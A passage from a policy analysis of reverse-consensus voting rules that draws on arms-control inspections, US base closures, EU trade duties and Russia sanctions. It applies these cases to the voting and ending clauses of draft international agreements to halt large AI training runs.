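Governments could still weaken the office without contesting its recommendations. The post was vacant from August 2017 to July 2018, while petitioners waited. Ombudspersons worked on consultants' contracts, without the job security of a judge or a senior UN official. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who took over in 2018, resigned in 2021 after complaining that the arrangements did not guarantee the office's independence. The Ombudsperson also depends on governments for secret information and cannot compel them to share it.

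### Inspections on demand

Two arms control treaties signed within four years of each other use opposite voting rules for inspecting a member suspected of cheating. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, another member can demand an inspection of any site on the suspected member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from an executive council of 51.

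| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1993 | 1996 |
| Time for the council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Votes required | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve one |
| If the council is divided | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Once inspectors are at work | They have 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more | They continue after a progress report unless a majority of the council stops them |

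The voting rule makes a large difference. On the chemical weapons council, 11 members can stop an inspection from being blocked by not voting to reject it, even if they say nothing in its favour. If the accusing and accused states both sit on the council, nine other members are enough, because those two states may not vote. On the test ban council, 22 members can prevent an inspection by abstaining.

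Part of the reason for the difference is technical. A plant that makes pesticides can also make some chemical weapons, and nobody can tell from a distance which it is making. A visit may be the only way to find out, and it has to happen before the evidence disappears. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so monitoring stations in other countries can often detect it. Inspectors would still look for radioactive gases and aftershocks to confirm what had happened, but the test ban treaty depends on inspections less than the chemical weapons treaty does.

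Politics mattered at least as much. Several governments, especially China, feared that the United States would use its superior intelligence gathering to demand inspections near sensitive military sites. China wanted each inspection to need approval by a two-thirds majority, while Western governments generally preferred a rule that made inspections hard to stop. The chairman's 1996 draft required half the council, and China agreed to a compromise of 30 votes. The negotiators then used a reverse majority for the next stage. An inspection continues beyond the first progress report unless at least 26 members vote to end it.

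The chemical weapons negotiators had the same worry and addressed it elsewhere in the treaty. In 1984 the United States had proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime", but by 1991 it had become reluctant to open its own secret sites. The final treaty lets the inspected state wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. It can then cover equipment, lock away papers and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter. Governments could accept a reverse rule on whether an inspection goes ahead partly because they kept so much control over what inspectors see.

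No member demanded such an inspection in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997, although the United States publicly accused several members of breaking it. The voting rule cannot be the obstacle, because no request reached a vote. A government that demands an inspection risks the credibility of its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the delay to clean up, that state can say it has been cleared and may demand an inspection in return.

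Members preferred milder procedures. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the treaty's inspectorate to test samples on British soil, which avoided a confrontation over access to Russia. For Syria, the executive council agreed in 2013 that inspectors could visit any site a member named as part of the weapons programme, unless the inspectorate's director-general considered the visit unwarranted. The circumstances were unusual, because Syria had just agreed to disarm under threat of American air strikes, but letting an official decide instead of the accuser made it easier to send inspectors.

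No state has made a real request under the test ban's rule, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 states named in an annex must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. The organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect has practised inspections in Kazakhstan and Jordan. Neither treaty's record shows how a council would vote, but the chemical weapons case shows that a reverse rule achieves little if the only party able to start the process has good reasons not to.

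### American military bases

The United States used a reverse rule to close military bases, which members of Congress had long protected because the bases brought jobs to their districts. A 1977 law required studies and advance notice before a closure, and opponents used the delays to prevent any major closure over the next decade. From 1988 Congress let an independent commission draw up the list of bases to close. Under the procedure adopted in 1990, the Pentagon proposes closures, the commission reviews and changes them, and the president accepts or returns the whole list. An accepted list takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution rejecting all of it within 45 days. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents may need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to block the list.

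All five lists of base closures, from 1988 to 2005, took effect, and they closed more than 350 installations. Congress never came close to rejecting one. In 2005 the House of Representatives voted against rejection by 324 to 85. Members with a threatened base could vote to reject the list and tell their voters they had tried, while the majority, whose bases were safe, had no reason to reopen the argument. The ban on amendments kept members from trading votes to remove one another's bases until the list was empty.

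The pressure did move to the commission, as towns hired consultants and filled its hearings. In 2005 the commission approved most of the closures on the Pentagon's list but removed a submarine base in Connecticut, a naval shipyard in Maine and an air force base in South Dakota. It is hard to say whether it was giving in to the pressure, since the commissioners had serious doubts about the Pentagon's savings estimates.

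Congress found it easier to refuse a new base-closure commission than to reject a commission's list of closures. In 1995 President Bill Clinton accepted the closure of two large air force depots, in California and Texas, but promised to keep many of the jobs there under private contractors. Republicans accused him of playing politics with the process, and there was no further round of closures for ten years. During the 2010s Congress repeatedly turned down the Pentagon's requests for another round.

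### When a recommending body holds back

Making recommendations take effect automatically does not seem, by itself, to stop experts from making unwelcome ones. The base closure commissions proposed measures that eliminated thousands of voters' jobs, and the Ombudsperson regularly told governments that their evidence was not good enough. Both had to give an answer by a set date. The Commission formally had the same duty, but only after a finding in which it played a large part, and it could meet that duty by recommending no fine.

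The bodies also differed in how much they depended on those who disliked their advice. A base closure commission disbanded after finishing its list, so its members would never need a favour from the towns they had angered. The European Commission works with the same governments every week and needs their votes for almost everything else it wants. It valued Spain's cooperation more than a €2 billion fine. If this explanation is right, an independent fiscal council with no other business might have proposed the fines, though it would have had less authority to defend them.

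The four cases differ in too many ways to separate these causes. Only the Commission made comparable recommendations both before and after a reverse rule was introduced, and no deficit fines resulted in either period. The cases are therefore consistent with a narrower hypothesis, that a reverse rule puts more pressure on the recommending body, which is likely to give way if it can choose a harmless recommendation and has to keep working with the governments concerned. An expert body on AI scaling could have both problems. If its mandate let it set the computation limit as well as recommend the halt, it could propose a limit so high that no developer planned to reach it.

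## How does the rule shift bargaining power?

Governments usually negotiate before they vote. Because a reverse consensus rule changes the default outcome, it can change who makes concessions to whom in those talks, even if the members would adopt the same measure either way.

### Five members and 32 possible votes

The sociologist James Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968; final version 1971) sets out a way to measure the power that a voting rule gives to a group's members, regardless of what they want. Coleman separated a member's power to prevent a measure from its power to bring one about, which he called the power to initiate.

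Suppose five members each vote for or against a recommended measure. Their votes can form 2^5, or 32, patterns, and Coleman's method gives each pattern equal weight. The measure takes effect in only one pattern under ordinary consensus, when all five support it, but in 31 under reverse consensus, where it fails only if all five oppose it.

Let *w* be the number of patterns in which the measure takes effect, and *h* the number of those in which it would fail if one particular member changed sides. That member's power to prevent is *h*/*w*, the share of successful measures it could have stopped. Its power to initiate is *h*/(32 − *w*), the share of failed measures it could have saved.

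Under both consensus rules, *h* is 1 because a member's vote decides the result in only one case. Under ordinary consensus, this happens when the other four members all support the measure, and under reverse consensus, when they all oppose it. Switching from ordinary to reverse consensus therefore cuts each member's power to prevent from 1 to 1/31 and raises its power to initiate from 1/31 to 1.

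| The measure takes effect if | Patterns out of 32 | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five support it (ordinary consensus) | 1 | 1 | 1/31 | 1/16 |
| At least four support it | 6 | 2/3 | 2/13 | 1/4 |
| At least three support it (majority vote) | 16 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| At least two support it (reverse majority) | 26 | 2/13 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| At least one supports it (reverse consensus) | 31 | 1/31 | 1 | 1/16 |

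The last column gives the Banzhaf index, a better-known measure. The other four members can vote in 16 ways, and the index is the share of these in which the fifth member's vote decides the result. It is 1/16 under both consensus rules because it counts every decisive vote, whether that vote stops a proposal or saves one. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) shows that the Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures. Here that is 2/(1 + 31), and swapping the two measures doesn't change it.

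Many models of voting require a winning side to have more than half the votes, which excludes rules like reverse consensus. Without this requirement, two opposing groups could both win. For example, if any one of five states could set a limit on AI training by itself, one might choose 10^25 operations and another 10^26. Reverse consensus avoids this contradiction because the members vote on a single text from the recommending body. Leech calls excluding such rules a bad habit and gives the example of a fire alarm, which any one person may raise.

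Coleman also found that the UN Security Council's original rules left it almost unable to act, and that enlarging it reduced its power to act further. If abstentions are ignored, a resolution would have passed in 57 of 2,048 possible voting patterns (2.8 percent) in the original Council of 11, and would pass in 848 of 32,768 (2.6 percent) in today's Council of 15. The same figures apply to lifting an embargo with no end date.

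Coleman warned that these figures describe what the rules allow and cannot predict behaviour. Governments don't vote at random, and some care much more than others about a measure. His method also assumes that a decision has fixed consequences for each member, but governments can often bargain over those consequences by offering money or concessions on other issues.

### What the default outcome is worth

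Suppose a scaling halt applies to two states, A, which has leading AI developers, and B, which has none. Compared with continuing the halt, resuming scaling would be worth +10 to A and −2 to B, in billions of dollars or any other common unit. B would lose because its companies would fall further behind and it would bear some of the risk from the new systems.

If the default is to resume, scaling goes ahead unless both states agree to continue the halt. If it does, A gets 10 and B gets −2. B would pay at most 2 to prevent this, and A would want at least 10, so they can't reach a deal.

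If the default is a halt, scaling resumes only if both states vote to override it. Resuming would bring them a combined gain of 8, but A needs B's vote. If we assume they split the gain equally, A pays B 6 and each ends up with 4. But B would accept any payment above 2 and A would agree to any payment below 10, so the actual payment depends on how well each side bargains and how long it can wait.

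Now suppose that resuming is worth +5 to A and −9 to B, so the halt is better overall by 4. If the default is to resume, B has to pay A to stop. If they split the gain equally, B pays 7, which leaves A with 7 and B with −7. If the default is a halt, B refuses to override it and pays nothing.

| Value of resuming | Default | What happens | Payment | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
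| +10 to A, −2 to B | Resume | Scaling resumes | None | 10 | −2 |
| +10 to A, −2 to B | Halt | Scaling resumes | A pays B 6 | 4 | 4 |
| +5 to A, −9 to B | Resume | The halt continues | B pays A 7 | 7 | −7 |
| +5 to A, −9 to B | Halt | The halt continues | None | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the default has no effect on whether scaling resumes. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960, using disputes between neighbours over nuisances, that if people can bargain freely, they reach the same efficient result whoever has the legal right, but the right determines who pays. If A gains *a* from resuming and B loses *b*, changing the default from resuming to a halt transfers (*a* + *b*)/2 from A to B, which is 6 in the first case and 7 in the second.

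### When the bargain fails

If payments are impossible, the default determines the outcome. With a halt as the default, B blocks scaling even in the first case, and the two states miss a combined gain of 8. With resumption as the default, A resumes even in the second case, leaving the two states worse off by a combined 4. States might be unable to pay because voters would not accept it, or because no payment could make up for the harm. They can also offer access to chips, a share of the systems' use, or trade concessions instead of money.

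The bargain can also fail because A does not know how much B would lose from resuming. Even if B's loss is 2, B has a reason to claim it is 8 and ask for more. If A doesn't believe B, the talks may drag on while the default stays in place, even though both states would gain from a deal.

Unenforceable promises cause a different problem. Suppose A promises to pay B 6 after training a new model. Once B has voted for the override and A has finished training, B has no way to make A pay. B will therefore want the money first, but then A has to trust B to vote as agreed. Payments to continue a halt are also risky, because A could take B's 7 and later resume training in secret. The two sides could reduce the risk by paying in instalments, or by limiting an override to a year so that A needs B's vote again. A might also announce training runs it does not want, to be paid for cancelling them.

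How much A would pay for B's consent also depends on how easily A could leave the treaty. Suppose A would lose 3 in trade and goodwill by leaving. It could then leave, resume scaling and end up with 7, so it would never pay B more than 3 for an override. A payment of 3 would leave B with 1, instead of the 4 it would have if A could not leave. If states can leave a halt with little loss, its supporters have little bargaining power under any voting rule.

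If several members have to consent, each can hold out for payment. If four followers replace B and each loses 0.5 from resuming, the total gain is still 8, but an equal split among five states leaves A with 1.6. A has to pay each follower 2.1, for a total of 8.4, up from 6 with one follower. If each follower instead holds out for 3, A would have to pay 12, which is more than the 10 it gains from resuming, so it gives up.

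Each follower also has a reason to agree last. If A pays the first three 2.1 each in advance, it has spent 6.3 and still has no override. Resuming is still worth 10 to A and −0.5 to the last follower. If they split the net gain of 9.5 equally, A would pay another 5.25, bringing its total to 11.55, more than resuming is worth to it. A can avoid this by making every payment conditional on all four votes. But even a state that loses nothing from resuming can demand a share of the gain, because A needs its vote.

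A reverse majority weakens these holdouts. If an override takes four votes out of five, A needs only three of the four followers to vote with it. The follower that A leaves out suffers the same harm and gets nothing, so each has a reason to accept a small payment before the others do. Smaller payments make a mistaken halt cheaper to lift, but they also make it easier for a rich state to buy its way out of a justified one.

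Under ordinary consensus, any state could ask to be paid for agreeing to start a halt, even one with no plans to train large models. Reverse consensus moves this holdout problem to the point when the members want to lift the halt.

### Who chooses the default

The bargaining example took the halt as given, but in practice a recommending body decides whether to propose one and possibly how strict it should be. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse the power of a proposer who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters compare the proposal only with what happens if they reject it, so the worse that outcome is for them, the more the proposer can get.

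One of their examples is a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on replacing an old bridge. If the bridge is in good condition, voters will reject an expensive replacement. If the bridge is nearly unusable, they may approve a replacement that costs more than any of them wants to spend, because they cannot propose a cheaper one.

Oregon's school budgets provided a test of this effect. A school district could raise some tax without voter approval, up to a limit based on its 1916 spending. In many districts that limit was zero, so voters who rejected the school board's budget risked leaving schools with no local money. Between 1987 and 1990, a new rule set the fallback after a rejection at no less than the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large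 budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

The same reasoning applies to a computation limit. Suppose five states' ideal limits have strictness levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 0 means no limit. Each state prefers the option closer to its ideal and supports the recommendation in a tie. The recommending body wants the strictest limit it can get, members cannot amend its proposal, and there will be no limit if they reject it. Under ordinary consensus, the body can get a strictness of 2, because the state whose ideal is 1 would reject anything higher. Under majority vote, it can get 6. Under a reverse majority that needs four votes to reject, it can get 8, and under reverse consensus it can get 10.

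If the body recommends a limit of 10, all five states would prefer 5. But they can only accept 10 or reject it by consensus, and the state with the strictest ideal finds 10 no worse than having no limit, so 10 stands. If members could also replace a recommendation by consensus, they could agree on a milder limit. Much of the body's power therefore comes from the ban on amendments. The EU avoided such a ban for deficit fines by letting ministers change the amount.

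A sunset clause can also strengthen the recommending body. Romer and Rosenthal made this point about 1970s proposals to end US government programmes unless Congress renewed them. The proposals were meant to control spending, but an agency could use the threat of having no budget to win approval for a large one. If a halt on AI scaling lapsed each year unless renewed, the body that drafted the renewal could likewise offer governments a choice between a very strict limit and none.

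The result changes if the body can make several proposals in a row. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) model a legislature in which each vote sets the default for the next proposal. When the range of possible policies is wide enough, the proposer gets their favourite outcome whatever the first default was. A veto could stop this, since any member could refuse a step that would leave it worse off. But where a majority can decide, the right to keep making proposals may matter more than the original default.

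### Duties on Chinese electric cars

The EU sets anti-dumping duties through a similar mix of proposal and vote. An industry complains of dumping, and the European Commission investigates and can then propose a duty. *A Political-Economic Analysis of the Antidumping Procedure in the European Union* (Crombez and Vangerven, 2014) models a version in which a majority of governments must approve the duty. In the model, if everyone knows how much harm the imports do, the Commission proposes the duty it likes best among those that a majority prefers to no duty.

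For example, suppose imports have done 3 units of harm to an industry, and the government with the deciding vote wants to leave that industry 1 unit better off than before. The government's ideal duty is then 4. With no duty, the industry would be 4 units below the level the government wants, so the government will accept a duty of up to 8, which would put the industry 4 units above that level. If the Commission's ideal duty is 6, it can get 6, but if its ideal is 10, it proposes 8.

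Crombez and Vangerven also consider what happens when only the industry knows how much harm the imports have done. The industry has a reason to exaggerate the harm, and the further its aims are from the Commission's, the less the Commission can learn from its claims. An expert body that had to rely on AI developers for information about their models would face a similar problem, except that developers would have a reason to understate the danger.

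The EU now decides on these duties by reverse majority. In the model, this moves the deciding vote from the government in the middle to one more favourable to duties, so the Commission can propose a higher duty and still have it adopted.

In October 2024, EU governments voted under this rule on countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies, rather than anti-dumping duties. The duties added up to 35.3 percent to the usual 10 percent tariff on electric cars made in China. Ten governments voted in favour, 12 abstained, and five, including Germany and Hungary, voted against, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Definitive Duties Adopted by the EU on Chinese Battery Electric Vehicles* (2024). Blocking the duties would have required votes from 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population, according to Geggus's *Definitive tariffs on BEVs made in China approved in EU vote*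 (2024).

PISM's *In Landmark Decision, EU to Impose Definitive Tariffs on Chinese EVs* (2024) notes that abstentions worked in practice as votes in favour. Supporters had 46 percent of the vote by population, according to Automotive World's *Is the EU's EV tariff vote a fatal signal for Western OEMs?*, while opponents had about 23 percent and abstainers 31 percent. The duties would therefore have failed under a rule that required a qualified majority to approve them.

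The opponents were far from winning. Even if all 12 abstainers had voted against the duties, the opponents would have had 17 governments but only 54 percent of the population, and the duties would still have stood. Germany and China would also have had to win over a large supporter such as France. Under a rule that required approval, the actual vote would have blocked the duties.

PISM also expected the vote to strengthen the Commission's position in talks with China about an alternative to the duties, since the duties would now take effect if the two sides failed to agree.

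### When one government can end a sanction

The EU's sanctions on Russia usually have the opposite default, ending on a set date unless the member governments renew them unanimously. For years, the sanctions on listed people and companies needed renewal every six months. A government that objects can therefore ask for something in return for its vote.

These sanctions were due to expire on 15 September 2026. Other governments wanted a longer renewal this time to avoid having to bargain again so soon. But changing the interval also required unanimity, and Slovakia rejected a 12-month extension, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЄС не зміг домовитися про продовження санкцій проти Росії*. Slovakia demanded that the EU remove the Russian businessmen Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman from the list. With a day left, ambassadors extended the sanctions for just one week, according to Euronews' *French-Slovak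 veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026).

On 22 September the governments agreed to remove both men and extend the other listings for three years. Latvia had strongly opposed the removals, which had held up the deal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). It could have vetoed the deal too, but the sanctions might then have lapsed for everyone on the list. Latvia reportedly planned to abstain instead, which does not block a unanimous decision in the EU. A government gains leverage in this kind of bargaining by caring less than the others whether the measure survives.

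Sources disagree about who asked for the concession. The Brussels Times attributes the request to France and Luxembourg, and Euronews had described a joint French and Slovak veto. Kenyon (2026), in *Slovakia Blocks EU Russia Sanctions Rollover*, argues instead that France supported renewal and had offered Usmanov's removal as a compromise. Either way, the deadline forced the governments that wanted to keep the sanctions to give something up.

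In return, they did get an extension to 22 September 2029, according to The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026). With renewals every six months, the governments would have had to bargain five more times before then.

For several years, officials had mostly blamed Hungary for such delays. Diplomats hoped new sanctions would pass more easily after its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left office in 2026. But in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions*, Jozwiak describes how other governments then weakened the next package in disputes over Russian fish, travel visas and an oil price cap. Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026) therefore blames the treaty's unanimity rule rather than any one country.

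### The frozen Russian assets

The EU had already changed the default in one important case. In 2022 it froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of them at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. Before the change, the freeze also needed unanimous renewal every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have ended it by objecting, and Russia could have recovered the money.

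On 12 December 2025, EU governments banned any transfer of the assets under Article 122 of an EU treaty, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority. The ban, set out in *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), has no expiry date. It is to end when Russia stops the war, pays enough reparations for Ukraine's reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the ban every year, starting by 31 December 2026. To lift it, the Commission must propose an amendment and a qualified majority must approve it, as Kreilinger (2025) explains in *Article 122 TFEU*.

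| Measure | If governments decide nothing | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on Chinese electric cars | The duties apply | A qualified majority to reject them |
| Sanctions on listed people and companies | They end on a set date | Unanimity to renew them |
| Freeze on Russian central bank assets, until December 2025 | It ends after six months | Unanimity to renew it |
| Ban on transferring those assets, since December 2025 | It continues | A Commission proposal and a qualified majority to end it |

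This removed a single government's leverage over the assets. An outside power that wanted them released could previously have focused on persuading one government, but now it has to persuade the Commission and 15 governments. The change mattered at the time because a US-backed peace plan would have put some of the assets into American-led investments.

Under the changed rule, if the Commission proposes ending the ban, its supporters need 13 governments, or at least four with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, to keep it. This is not reverse consensus, because one supporter can't preserve the ban alone. Supporters of a halt on AI scaling could use a similar rule if they wanted to protect the halt from a single defector without letting a single state prolong it.

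IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* argues that Hungary and its partners could have blocked the decision and chose not to object. By Kreilinger's account, however, no government had a veto over the decision itself. The governments voted in writing, which requires everyone's agreement to the procedure, so Hungary could probably have forced a vote at a meeting. It would still have needed allies to win that vote. Orbán called the decision unlawful.

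Others also doubt that Article 122 allows the ban. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that it is really foreign policy, which requires unanimity under the treaties. Russia's central bank has made a similar argument in the EU's General Court, as O'Kane (2026) reports in *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*. If the bank wins, individual governments could regain their leverage, although Kreilinger thinks the court would probably keep the regulation's effects in place.

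Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Kreilinger also warned that outvoted governments might retaliate by vetoing other decisions, since most sanctions still need everyone's consent. Slovakia's veto nine months later does not clearly fit that prediction, because Slovakia demanded the removal of two names, which had nothing to do with the frozen assets. But it did show that a government can still veto other measures after the default changes for one.

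### Bargaining before joining

A government that can foresee these effects will try to negotiate over them before it accepts the rule. Slovakia gave up a chance to bargain that came every six months, and the EU removed two names from its sanctions list as part of the same deal. The United States gave up the power to block trade rulings only as part of an exchange over its Section 301 penalties. It also accepted the end of UN sanctions on Iran with a snapback that let it restore them.

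Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Dynamics of Policymaking* models negotiations in which each agreement becomes the status quo for the next. A proposer in the model sometimes asks for less than it could get now because of what the agreement would let others do later. States negotiating a halt would also have to consider who might control the recommending body in ten years, and which governments might then refuse to join an override.

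Before they sign, A and B can calculate what each default is worth to them. Suppose they think two cases are equally likely: resuming gives A +10 and B −2, or it gives A +5 and B −9. Suppose also that they will be able to pay each other later. If the default is to resume, A expects 8.5 on average and B expects −4.5. If the default is a halt, each expects 2. A will therefore demand at least 6.5 to accept a halt as the default, which is all that B would gain from it. When bargaining works this well, making a halt the default produces no overall benefit.

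The default matters more if the states can pay each other when they sign but not afterwards. A halt then always continues, because B will never agree to override it without being paid. If the two cases are equally likely, A expects to lose 7.5 from accepting a halt as the default and B expects to gain only 5.5, so B can't offer enough to compensate A. They can agree on this default only if they think the second case, in which the halt is better overall, is at least twice as likely as the first.

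Trade negotiators had an advantage because most large trading states could expect to win some disputes and lose others, so a rule that hurt them in one case would help them in another. A state that leads in AI may expect to be the one asking for an override every time. It could refuse to join, or join only if the treaty gave the expert body a narrow mandate, set a high computation limit and made it easy to leave. Supporters might then get their voting rule, but the expert body could rarely use it.

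## Who could start and end a halt under existing draft AI agreements?

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several agreements that would stop the largest AI training runs, but no government has signed one. The drafting has focused mostly on where to set the limit and how to catch cheats. The clauses on who can change the limit are short, but they determine what happens when governments disagree.

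The first drafts barely dealt with voting. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems that take more than 10^24 operations to develop. States would meet at least once a year to review the limit and negotiate to create an agency that could adjust it. The agency could also lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The articles on the review and the agency contain no voting rule, so it is unclear whether one state could block either decision.

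In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for AI agreements, which would start regulating training at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and added a treaty of their own. Several governments have AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The treaty would let a network of these institutes order a pause in development above a compute limit if the risks were unacceptable, rather than just recommend one to governments.

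### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was trained with about four times that many. The ban is part of the agreement itself, so nobody has to recommend it or vote for it later.

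An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the expert work and proposes changes to the limits. Under Article III, any new Council decision needs the support of both countries. Either country can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries that join have no vote, even on amendments, which take effect once the Council agrees on them.

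Suppose the technical body recommends lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 operations. If China objects, the limit stays at 10^24. If the body instead recommends raising the limit to 10^25 and the United States objects, it also stays at 10^24. Either country can therefore preserve the original ban or stop a new restriction. The need for consensus, which Scher and colleagues present as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement, protects equally against pressure to strengthen it.

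A computation limit that nobody can lower gets weaker as training methods improve. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a training run of 10^24 operations three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. But its commentary says some progress may be impossible to stop, in which case the technical body would need to lower the limit from time to time, with both countries' consent.

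If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the Director-General lowered the limit on 1 March and either country withheld approval, the limit would return to 10^24 at the end of the month. Article III does not settle whether a country could use its general veto within the thirty days, or whether the Director-General could issue the same change again afterwards.

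The draft gives the United States and China each one way to tighten the rules alone. Every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side may refuse. If the United States wanted a limit of 10^23 and China did not, American inspectors could refuse every run above 10^23 anywhere in the coalition. This would keep new runs at or below 10^23, although the formal limit would still be 10^24.

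This power does not cover runs below 10^22 operations, which need no approval. Training is becoming three times as efficient each year, so such runs could match today's 10^24 runs after a little over four years. The United States would then need China's agreement to lower the 10^22 threshold. The inspectors' power applies before a run begins. If monitoring later finds worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause, but either country could veto the order under Article III.

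Appointing the Director-General and adopting the budget also require both countries' agreement, and Article III provides no fallback if they disagree. The same weakness let the United States close the WTO's appeals stage. Here, an empty Director-General's post would mean that nobody could order an emergency tightening, but the original ban would still stand.

The agreement has no end date. The paper suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. It doesn't name anyone to certify that these conditions have been met, so in practice the halt ends when the United States and China both want it to.

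A country can also leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger. It must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members may still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence. The United States or China would therefore lose most of its AI industry by leaving, so if one of them wants the limit relaxed, the other has a stronger bargaining position.

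### A council that decides by majority

The online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Much of the text matches the MIRI draft, including the limit of 10^24 operations, but the voting rules are very different. The treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members serve two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

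The agency's Director-General can again make emergency changes for thirty days. The council then has 24 hours to look for consensus, after which a majority of the members present and voting decides. If all 15 vote, eight can make a lower limit permanent over the objections of the United States and China. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes would be enough if only ten attended.

A majority can also approve a higher limit if the agency's staff propose one. Yet exempting a particular activity from the limit, such as training a medical model, takes two thirds of the council, or ten votes. It would be easier to raise the limit for everyone than to make one exception. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the writers warn that they are not well versed in international law.

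The two drafts also differ on what happens when reviewers do not respond. Under the book's treaty, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations may go ahead if the agency has not responded within thirty days, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. Under the MIRI draft, such a run cannot start until both inspectors have signed.

Amendments to the book's treaty require every state's acceptance, but if the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. As with reverse consensus, the recommendation takes effect if nobody acts. But one rejection is enough to defeat it, so this is ordinary consensus with silence counting as consent.

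The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same clause for technical changes, but an objection there only sends the proposal to the full membership, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The book's treaty has no second stage, so a single government could block an amendment that every other member had accepted.

Majority voting would make the limit much easier to update than it is under the MIRI draft, but it would also make the treaty harder to sign. The United States and China would have two of the 15 votes on rules that mostly constrain their own companies. Scher and colleagues gave the two countries control of the Council because no agreement would work without them.

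### How a halt would end

Both draft agreements would continue indefinitely. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when governments should relax such an agreement. Finke assumes that China and NATO members have agreed on a computation limit like MIRI's, and that some country outside the agreement might eventually catch up. Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None named an achievement that would end the whole agreement. They mainly set out how a state could leave before the goal was met.

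The paper judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here in Finke's order of importance:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies or governments try to game it.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the condition has been met.
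- Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

| What would relax or end the halt | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| One state's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
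| A single global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that states agree on later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The option with no condition comes close to reverse consensus. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. So if a halt had no end date and no right to withdraw, one party could keep it going by refusing to end it. Finke rates this option's accuracy as only medium because the halt might outlast the danger.

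Interested parties could exploit the other options. If developers expected a time limit to pass without renewal, they could spend the final months preparing to scale up. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage AI-related incidents. And if the halt could end only once a certain country had joined a global project, that country could prolong it by staying out.

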